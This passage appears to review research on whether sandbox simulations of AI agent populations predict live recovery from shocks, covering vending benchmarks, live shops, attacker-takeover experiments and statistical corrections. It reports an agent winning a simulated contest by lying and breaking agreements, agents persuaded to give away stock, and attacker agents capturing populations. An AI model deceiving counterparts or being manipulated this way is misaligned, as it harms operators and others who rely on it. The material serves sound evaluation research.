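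Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because the result of a tool call depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and a judge tried to tell the simulated records from the real ones. The judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed flaws that another model would notice.

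Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Simulations based on old public conversations can therefore roughly rank models, at least for ordinary chat.

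### From single replies to a whole population

Deployment simulation predicts how often a model misbehaves in a single reply, but not how a population of agents recovers. The conversation up to that reply is fixed, so a new error cannot change what anyone does next. In a live population, that error might reach other agents and cause more errors.

Suppose agents introduce 10 new faulty messages per round on their own, and each existing faulty message leads to s more in the next round. The number of faulty messages settles at

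10 / (1 − s).

This is 50 if s is 0.80 and 100 if s is 0.90. So two populations can introduce new errors at the same rate while one has twice as many errors in circulation and takes twice as long to recover. They would look the same in a simulation that measured only the rate of new errors.

Researchers could adapt the method to estimate the slope s. They would select logged cases in which an agent received a faulty message, have the new model respond, and count how many errors it passed on. The estimate would have to be much more accurate than the forecasts for GPT-5.4, whose median error was a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size could turn a true slope of 0.90 into an estimate of 0.60, which would reduce the estimated return time from 10 rounds to 2.5. The estimate of s might well be more accurate than those forecasts, because responses to a faulty message are easier to count than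 misbehaviours that occur a few times in 100,000 replies.

A simulation of one million conversations will probably also miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. In a chatbot, that failure might affect one user, but in an agent population near a tipping point, a single occurrence could start a collapse.

The study also suggests that before relying on a sandbox to predict recovery after an upgrade, a team should check whether its predictions are more accurate than assuming the population will recover as fast as it did before.

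### A simulated market that improved live sales

Wang, Zhao and Ma (2027), in *MAS4BE*, simulated a whole population and tested the results in a live business. The business is an online platform that sells services such as advertising to merchants, and its salespeople can contact only a few merchants a day. The sandbox contains simulated versions of about 20,000 merchants and 30 salespeople. Language models generate the sales conversations, while fixed rules limit how much a conversation can change a merchant's willingness to buy. Simulated merchants also influence others in the same industry or region.

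The live trial randomly divided 29,526 merchants into three equal groups, and the platform ranked merchants for contact differently in each.

| Ranking method | Merchants who made a first purchase within 28 days |
|---|---|
| Existing sales score | 1.85% |
| Existing score and time since last contact | 1.89% |
| The same, with information from the sandbox | 2.43% |

The sandbox information raised the purchase rate by 0.54 percentage points, or about 53 extra buyers among 9,842 merchants. The 95% range runs from 0.07 to 1.01 points, so the true effect could be very small. The trial covered one platform in one region.

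This result supports the limited ranking claim that the sandbox helped identify which merchants were worth contacting. It doesn't establish that simulating a population was the best way to identify them. In a separate test on past data, Wang and colleagues added either a sandbox signal or the industry's actual recent sales rate to a model that predicts purchases. The sandbox signal improved the model 88% as much as the actual sales rate did. The live trial had no group that used recent sales rates instead of the sandbox, so a simple average might have worked just as well.

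The sandbox's simulated willingness to buy also rose and fell with the actual daily purchase rate. Over 28 days, the correlation between them was 0.80 to 0.89 for the four services tested. The average was 0.84, compared with 0.70 for a version with rules but no language models and 0.59 for the best method that didn't simulate a population. However, correlation doesn't measure whether the overall level is right. In a separate test of one service, the sandbox produced 35 to 41 sales a day, compared with about 24 in reality.

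A sandbox can also have a high daily correlation with live results but the wrong recovery rate. The sandbox receives fresh data on merchants and markets every day, so it does not have to predict a whole month from its starting point. Suppose a shock lowers a live outcome by 20 points, and the response slope is 0.90 live but 0.80 in the sandbox. The table compares a sandbox that researchers reset to the live state every day with one that runs freely after the shock.

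| Days after the shock | Actual shortfall | Forecast with daily resets | Forecast made on the day of the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 2.1 |

The forecasts with daily resets are always 11% too low, so their correlation with the actual shortfall is 1, even though the return time is 5 days in the sandbox and 10 days in the live system. To test a recovery forecast, researchers have to let the sandbox run freely after the shock.

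When Wang and colleagues raised each salesperson's daily limit in the sandbox from 3 contacts to 10, simulated sales rose by 14.7%. Raising it to 20 had no further effect. This is the part of the study most like a shock experiment, but nobody tried these limits in the real business. The merchants and salespeople in that business were also human, so even a matching live result would be only indirect evidence about a live population of agents.

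### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a vending machine is one of the few tasks that exist in both a simulated and a live version. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates prices, orders stock and pays a daily fee of $2. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries can be late, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs added these difficulties after running real machines. On the benchmark's leaderboard, which averages five runs per model, GPT-6 Astra ranks first with a final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

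The best-known live version is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell metal cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, although the shop had expanded to New York and London.

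Newer models tend to do better in the simulation, so the live improvement is consistent with the simulation's ranking of models holding in deployment. But Anthropic also gave the agent better tools, a record of what it had paid for each item, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers these checks among the most effective changes. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. These changes may explain more of the improvement than the newer models do.

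A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

The live shop also faced customers determined to exploit it. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked an agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The winning agent in a simulated competition had nearly the opposite fault. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won by lying to competitors and breaking 11 agreements. The models were different, so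 the contrast doesn't prove that the setting changed the behaviour, but it suggests that a high simulated profit is weak evidence that an agent will resist a persuasive customer.

Newer live tests give little evidence that sandbox scores carry over to live deployment. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five real online businesses with $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours without human help.

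| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the live results by spending little and selling nothing. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it, and Astra came last when ranked by sales. An earlier Astra model also leads the simulated leaderboard, so a ranking can seem to transfer even when the live result has little to do with the ability the sandbox was meant to measure.

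Other live businesses have struggled too. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven agents earned nothing in 72 hours, and that almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time. Three days is too short to show whether a business would be profitable over a year. However, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that a café run by an Andon Labs agent was still unprofitable in November 2026, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. Vending-Bench generates customers with a formula based on season, weather and price, whereas a real business can set sensible prices and still attract hardly anyone.

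The most important difference for resilience may be who repaired the damage. In the simulation, the agent is told it will get no additional help. In the live shop, employees were voting on a name for the chief-executive agent when the shopkeeper agent mistakenly announced that one of them, Mihir, had been elected to the job. The project's overseers had to step in and give the job to the agent they had already chosen. On another occasion, the agents were about to agree to an illegal contract for onions until an employee told them about the law. Anthropic notes that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". A recovery time from the live shop would therefore include people's work, unlike one from the simulation.

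Andon Labs is also developing "digital clones", which copy the state of a live business into a simulation (ZenML, *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*). Researchers could clone a shop just before a supplier fails, put the clone through the same failure, and compare its recovery with the real shop's. The comparison would be fair only if the clone received the same human help as the shop or the researchers recorded when people intervened.

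### Judging tests by how well they predict

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that researchers should judge agents by how well their results hold up in new conditions, not just by their average score on one test. They define this property, predictive validity, as the correlation between agents' ranking in the original test and their ranking outside it.

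The main example is a competition with 149 teams, whose agents worked on industrial maintenance tasks. Teams could see a public ranking, and the organizers also ranked them on a hidden set of tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, and −0.13 for carrying out the tasks, across 13 teams. With so few teams, the second figure is very uncertain (the 95% range is −0.64 to 0.45), but it gives no reason to trust the public ranking for carrying out tasks.

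Patel and colleagues propose three checks of increasing difficulty: holding back some tasks at random, holding back a whole category of tasks, and changing the wording and adding irrelevant details. They regard failure on the first check as damning but success as uninformative. The second check is more realistic. In one study they review, the success rate was 84.1% on problems with bearings and 42.7% on problems with motors, although the tasks had the same format.

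They also propose a score for each agent:

PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in its rank across the checks) − γ × (variation in its scores across tasks).

The weights α, β and γ would be fitted to data, but nobody has done this yet. If β is large, the score could reward the wrong agent. An agent that ranks first, first and fifth on the three checks would lose points for inconsistency, while one that ranks sixth every time would not, even though it is worse on every check. An operator choosing between designs would do better to compare each design's worst result.

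The three checks are easy to apply to resilience. A team could rank several population designs by recovery time, then repeat the ranking with new tasks, new kinds of shock and reworded faulty messages. If the order changes within the sandbox, the team has little reason to expect it to hold in live deployment. If the order stays the same, the designs have passed a necessary test, but the team still lacks evidence from live deployment. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, have no data connecting their proposed rankings to results such as fewer incidents in deployed systems.

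Such data may be slow to appear, because many companies never produce a test score to compare with live results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the deployments in its case studies had no set of benchmark tasks. Their teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of two versions.

### Recovery remains untested

No study has yet directly compared recovery in a sandbox with recovery in its live counterpart. The closest results concern single replies, merchants' purchases and business profits. Among these results, predictions of rankings have the best support. No study tests whether a live population is on the same side of a tipping point as its sandbox.

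A first study could avoid causing damage by using changes that companies already make, such as replacing models, changing tools and moving agents between servers, all of which disturb a population. Researchers could publish a forecast of the recovery before a planned change, then measure the live population in the same way as the sandbox. They would also need a no-change forecast for comparison, since OpenAI's results show how well such a forecast can perform.

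Even the modest claim that a sandbox can rank designs by resilience needs several live comparisons to support it. A sandbox with no predictive value would still pick the more resilient of two designs half the time. It would be right in all of five independent comparisons about 3% of the time, so five correct predictions out of five would be reasonable evidence for the claim. Showing that the population always recovers would take more evidence. If ten independent live shocks all faded, the true share of such shocks that cause a collapse could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

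## Correcting a sandbox estimate with live data

Operators who can't run a live experiment on recovery often have some live data, such as a month of ordinary logs, records of a few incidents, or results from a small group of deployed agents. They can correct a sandbox estimate in four main ways, one of which needs no live data.

| Correction | Live data needed | Assumption | Case that breaks it |
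|---|---|---|---|
| Safety factor | None | The live result is worse by at most a known multiple | The population is near a threshold |
| Forecast from ordinary logs | What each agent read and then did | Agents respond to messages during a shock as they do on an ordinary day | The shock produces situations that are rare in the logs |
| Paired correction | Some shocks observed both live and in the sandbox | The live shocks are a random sample | People recorded only the worst incidents |
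| Staged release | A small live group | The small group behaves like the full deployment | New agents in the small group deal mostly with old ones |

### Safety factors

Reid and colleagues propose estimating the live failure rate by multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor. If 4% of sandbox shocks cause a collapse and the factor is 3, the operator plans for 12%. They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a simple environment and a larger one for a complex environment, but leave the number to the operator's judgement. A record of the errors in past forecasts would be a better basis for choosing it. OpenAI has such a record for its forecasts of misbehaviour, but nobody has one for forecasts of recovery.

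If the sandbox population never collapses, p is zero and so is p × n. After 50 runs without a collapse, the true rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, so the operator should multiply that upper limit by n instead. Reid and colleagues also recommend stressing the system deliberately, because ordinary runs may never produce a rare failure.

Multiplying the sandbox return time by a fixed factor fails near a threshold. If the live slope is 10% higher than the sandbox slope, the right factor is 1.1 at a sandbox slope of 0.50 but 10 at 0.90, and no factor is large enough at 0.95. Adding a margin to the slope and then recalculating the return time is safer. A 10% margin would give the right answer in all three cases, though the operator still has to guess the size of the margin.

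The same problem arises with failure rates. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani put between one and six attackers into a group of 12 agents, with four runs for each number. The attackers took over in 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 and 4 runs. A team that had tested only one or two attackers would have measured a failure rate of zero, which multiplying by a correction factor can't change, although three attackers took over in two of the four runs. Four runs for each number are too few to show exactly where the threshold lies.

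### Forecasting an attack from ordinary logs

Magistrali and Shani mainly asked whether a population's undisturbed behaviour predicts its response to an attack. Their agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, and played security analysts. Each received the same alert about data leaving a company's network and had to escalate it to a person or dismiss it as harmless. In each round, the researchers drew 12 random pairs of agents. The agents in a pair chose without seeing each other's current choice, then stored both choices in a memory of their last five encounters. Under the prompt's scoring, agents gained 100 points for matching a partner and lost 50 for differing, which explicitly encouraged conformity. After 15 undisturbed rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

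The forecast uses only the undisturbed rounds. For each number d from 0 to 5, the researchers calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismissed the alert when d of its last five partners had done so. Now suppose k of the N agents are attackers and the honest agents dismiss with probability m. A random partner of an honest agent then dismisses with probability

φ = [k + (N − k − 1)m] / (N − 1).

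If the five remembered choices are independent, the honest agents' next dismissal rate is

F(m) = Σ C(5, d) φᵈ (1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5,

where C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d encounters out of five. The forecast is the fixed point, the value of m for which F(m) = m. At that rate, the agents' choices produce memories that lead to the same rate again. The table shows the results for the main alert, a borderline case where dismissal was defensible. (The forecasts for 12 agents used a slightly simpler φ, in which an agent could be its own partner.)

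| Agents | Attackers | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.710 | 0.681 |
| 48 | 16 | 0.656 | 0.626 |
| 48 | 24 | 0.707 | 0.674 |

The researchers had set a generous tolerance of 0.05. Guessing 0.65 every time would also have passed for the three attacks on 12 agents, but with an average error of 0.029, compared with 0.006 for the forecast. The forecast also beat estimates interpolated from real attacks with one, three and six attackers, whose average errors were 0.016 to 0.021. Magistrali and Shani had seen those attacks when they chose this type of model, so the test was not completely blind.

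In 12 further tests with 12, 24 or 48 agents, every forecast was within 0.05 of the observed average, but eight of the averages fell below the narrower range the model predicted. The method overestimated dismissal, so it at least erred on the cautious side. Part of the error arose because the model ran on different software from that used for the original logs. New logs from the second system would have removed about a quarter of the error during attacks.

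### When ordinary logs are not enough

The method did worse on a second alert, identical except that one unimportant log entry was missing. Agents dismissed this alert much less often when undisturbed. The table gives the published values of g(d), with the frequency of each memory calculated from the equation.

| Dismissals among last five partners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
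| Probability that the agent dismisses | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Frequency when undisturbed | 25% | 40% | 26% | 8% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Frequency with six attackers | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 25% | 40% | 26% |

With six attackers, the fixed point is 0.48, but the observed rate at the end of a 30-round attack was 0.60. About two thirds of decisions in the attack should follow four or five remembered dismissals, but the undisturbed logs contained only 97 decisions with four and 11 with five. The gap may reflect this lack of data, and agents may also respond differently during an attack.

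This is a serious problem for healthy live populations. If 2% of messages are faulty and faults are independent, the chance that an agent reading five messages sees four or more faulty ones is less than one in a million. A year of logs could be enough to measure precisely how agents respond to one faulty message, yet include no cases where an agent saw four. The main alert was easier to forecast because the undisturbed agents were already split almost evenly, so they often saw every combination.

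Some models' answers vary too little to provide a suitable response to measure. Magistrali and Shani tried versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and Google's Gemma, and each gave nearly the same answer to a given alert every time. Such agents might resist an attack or switch abruptly, and the logs aren't enough to tell which.

The forecast also counts messages without accounting for their content. In another test, a written rule forbade dismissal because an audit record was missing. Six attackers who gave persuasive reasons raised the honest agents' dismissal rate to 0.049, about five times the forecast. The forecast still counted as a success because its error of 0.039 was within the tolerance. An operator who cares about rare violations should judge the forecast by the ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate.

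In six matched comparisons on the main alert, attackers raised the dismissal rate by 14.0 percentage points when honest agents' reasons were hidden and by 2.8 points when they were visible. But showing the reasons also raised the dismissal rate without attackers from 55.9% to 62.0%, and attackers took over in every run either way. With visible reasons, the population moved less under attack but started closer to the takeover level, so a sandbox report should give both the starting level and the change.

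### Recovery and warning signs

Magistrali and Shani counted a population as captured if at least three quarters of its honest agents dismissed the alert at the end of three successive rounds. After a capture, they tried three remedies in four runs each: replacing the attackers with new honest agents, making the attackers honest but keeping their memories, and removing the attackers. The average dismissal rate returned to the forecast range with each remedy. But these ranges were wide, at about 0.13 to 0.19 from end to end, and they calculated that averages of four runs would almost never fall outside them if the model was right.

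Individual runs recovered less reliably than the average. The rate ended within 0.05 of its starting level in all four runs where attackers were replaced, three of the four where they were converted, and one of the four where they were removed. All four populations with removed attackers later met the capture criterion again. Removal left only six agents, so chance probably had more influence, but the researchers also watched these populations for longer. An operator with one live population needs to know how much individual runs vary as well as the average.

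Rising variance was a poor warning signal. Across 84 runs, an alarm set to have a false-alarm rate of at most 10% preceded only one of 18 captures. Many captures may have been chance fluctuations around a stable average. One of eight undisturbed populations of 12 agents met the capture criterion without any attackers.

The fitted equation supports a limited claim about thresholds. Its slope is at most 0.904 at any dismissal rate, so it has only one fixed point, and the modeled population always returns there once the attackers are gone. But the 95% range for this maximum slope is 0.78 to 1.02, so the data don't quite rule out more than one fixed point. The study has no estimate of the return time because the populations recovered too quickly for the planned measurement.

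### Using live logs

All these results come from a sandbox with one small model. The method is promising because live logs could supply the same input without anyone disturbing the live population. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that such logs contain agents' responses to other agents. In a month of data on 148,000 Moltbook agents, threads with early hostile posts had more conflict in later replies.

A live version of the estimate would have to separate agents' influence on each other from the circumstances they share. Suppose half of all alerts are harmless, and agents dismiss 90% of these and 10% of the rest, ignoring each other's decisions. An alert that five colleagues have dismissed is almost certainly harmless, so the next agent dismisses it about 90% of the time, compared with about 10% if none of the five dismissed it. The logs would therefore show a strong response to colleagues even though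 there is none. Magistrali and Shani avoided this problem by giving every agent the same alert. A live operator could compare agents that handled the same case, or randomize which colleagues' messages an agent sees first.

Tests on isolated copies of agents cannot always replace logs. When Magistrali and Shani gave a single agent invented histories and used its responses to forecast the undisturbed population, the forecast was 0.18 too high. An operator should therefore check that copies reproduce the live population's ordinary behaviour before using them to forecast its response to a shock.

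### A paired correction

A few live shocks can correct a large number of sandbox results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. In this application, the sandbox provides the predictions:

corrected mean = average sandbox result + average of (live result − sandbox result) over the pairs.

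Suppose a team has tested 40 types of shock in a sandbox. The population took 12 rounds to recover on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across the types. The team has also observed six of these types live, chosen at random. Recovery took an average of 5 rounds longer live, with a standard deviation of 3. The corrected mean is 12 + 5 = 17 rounds, and its standard error is

√(3²/6 + 4²/40) = √(1.5 + 0.4) ≈ 1.4 rounds.

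The 95% range, allowing for the small number of pairs, is about 14 to 20 rounds. If the team had treated its 40 sandbox results as live ones, it would have reported 12 rounds with a standard error of 0.6, which is much more precise but wrong.

The sandbox is useful here because it predicts which shocks are worse. If the live delay is unrelated to the sandbox recovery time, live recovery times have a standard deviation of 5. Six live shocks alone would then give a standard error of 2.0, and the team would need about 13 to reach 1.4. Unlimited sandbox tests would reduce the standard error only to 1.2, because the uncertainty about the live delay remains. To reach 1.0 with 40 sandbox types, the team would need 15 pairs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many accurate measurements to take.

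Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested this kind of correction on physical robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They paired 60 real trials with simulated ones and added hundreds of further simulations. When real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. The reduction was over 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at −0.05. These reductions are worthwhile but modest, and a sandbox whose results don't differ between mild and severe shocks would provide none.

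A refinement of the method gives the sandbox less weight if it seems to predict poorly. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with few pairs this can be worse than using the live data alone, because the weight is itself uncertain. For normally distributed data and n pairs, the refinement helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.5 for six pairs. A more careful version estimates the weight on one half of the pairs and applies it to the other, but with six pairs it can't help, because it would need a correlation above 1. The correlation in the example is 0.8, but an estimate of 0.8 from six pairs has a 95% range of about 0 to 0.98, so the team would need other evidence that its sandbox is informative.

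### Why six remembered incidents would mislead

The calculation assumes that live shocks are chosen at random, but most operators will have only the incidents that someone noticed, usually because recovery was slow. Suppose live recovery times follow a bell curve with a mean of 17 rounds and a standard deviation of 5, and staff write a report only if recovery takes more than 20 rounds. The reported incidents would average 23 rounds, and their average difference from the sandbox would be 7.2 rounds instead of 5. The corrected mean would be 19.2 rounds, which is closer to the true mean of 17 than the reported average of 23. Collecting more reports would make the team more confident in this estimate without removing the error.

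If an operator permits only mild shocks in the live system, the corrected estimate may instead overstate resilience to severe shocks, which can overwhelm the people who correct faults. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that every method they consider, including an analysis of the accurate measurements alone, is biased when selection for accurate measurement depends on the unobserved outcome itself.

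Researchers can sometimes correct for selection if it depends only on recorded features. For example, if staff record all shocks during the day but only half of those at night, researchers can count each recorded night shock twice. Weighting cannot correct for a type of shock that staff never record. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines a correction for selection on recorded features with one for changed conditions.

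Song and colleagues also warn against using the same data to build a prediction model and to correct it. A team that adjusts its sandbox until it reproduces six live incidents will find only small differences between sandbox and live results for those six, so the correction will look smaller and more certain than it should. The team needs new incidents to estimate the correction.

If a live population never recovers from one of the shocks, the average recovery time may not exist. The team could then estimate the share of shocks from which the population recovers within 50 rounds, or the median recovery time. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide a version of the method for the median. With either measure, a model update may make the correction outdated.

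### Staged release

An operator can also start with a small live deployment and expand it if recovery matches the forecast. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends limiting the first users, tools and connected systems. It notes that coordination failures may appear only over time and under realistic conditions. Its example is GovTech, which builds Singapore's digital public services. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to external tool servers.

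These restrictions reduce the possible damage, but they also remove routes by which faults could spread. Good recovery at this stage is therefore evidence about the restricted system, and the operator should measure recovery again after lifting each restriction.

Small groups also experience few natural faults. If each agent has a serious fault once in 1,000 days, 50 agents will have one or two in a month. The operator can get data sooner by causing small shocks, provided the people affected have agreed. Software companies call this chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix, which deliberately caused failures in its live systems to check that the systems could withstand them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

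A shock's effect has to be large enough to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. If 100 agents each independently answer correctly 80% of the time, the share of correct answers fluctuates with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A shock that lowers that share by 5 points is barely visible, and the operator would have to repeat it 16 times to reduce the standard error to 1 point. With 1,000 agents, the standard deviation is 1.3 points, so the same shock is clear after one or two attempts.

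More importantly, a small group may not behave like the full deployment. Suppose an operator adds new agents to a population of old ones. Each faulty message causes an average of 1.2 more faulty messages if both its sender and reader are new agents, and 0.5 otherwise. If messages go to random agents, the return time depends on the share of new agents as follows.

| Share of new agents | Response slope | Return time |
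|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | 2.0 rounds |
| 10% | 0.51 | 2.0 rounds |
| 50% | 0.73 | 3.7 rounds |
| 70% | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 80% | 1.00 | No recovery |

The operator would learn almost nothing by increasing the share of new agents from 2% to 10%, because they would still deal mostly with old ones. The operator could discover the problem earlier by also running a closed group in which new agents deal only with each other, where faults would grow by 20% per round. But chance affects a small closed group more than the full deployment. By measuring responses in both groups, the operator can forecast the return time at the next stage, and stop expanding if the population recovers more slowly than forecast.

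### What to report with an estimate

Others can correct a sandbox estimate only if they know how it was obtained. The table shows a hypothetical report for a population of purchasing agents.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of orders filled correctly; recovered when within 2 points of normal for five rounds |
| Shock | Random 10% of agents replaced once by agents with empty memories |
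| Result | Return time of 8 rounds (95% range 6 to 11); recovery in all 40 runs |
| Sizes and links | 100, 400 and 1,600 agents, each with eight regular partners |
| Models | 60% on model A, 40% on model B |
| Versions | Exact model versions, prompts, tools, settings and test dates; memories copied from the live system |
| Stakes | Fictional budgets that are not refilled after losses; owners cannot intervene |
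| People | A language model plays the customers; 50 tasks repeated with real customers |
| Time | One round corresponds to about 90 seconds live |
| Live evidence | Six randomly chosen shocks, none used to build the sandbox |
| Void if | Any model version changes, model B exceeds 50% of agents, or agents have more than 12 regular partners |

Settings that seem minor can matter. Magistrali and Shani ran their agents at a temperature of 0.7, which controls how random a model's choices are. They calculated that at 0.5, the upper limit on the slope would rise from 0.90 to 1.03, so the equation would no longer guarantee a single resting level. They did not run a population at that temperature. They also found that the probabilities for identical requests could differ by up to 0.04 when the server reused stored calculations. If a language model judges the outcome, the report should identify that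 model too. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking such a judge against people whenever the tasks, the links between agents or the models change.

The conditions that void the estimate should be specific enough to monitor. If the condition is "major changes to the system", whoever wants to keep using the estimate can decide whether a change counts as major. An operator can set an automatic alert for a specific condition, such as model B passing 50%.
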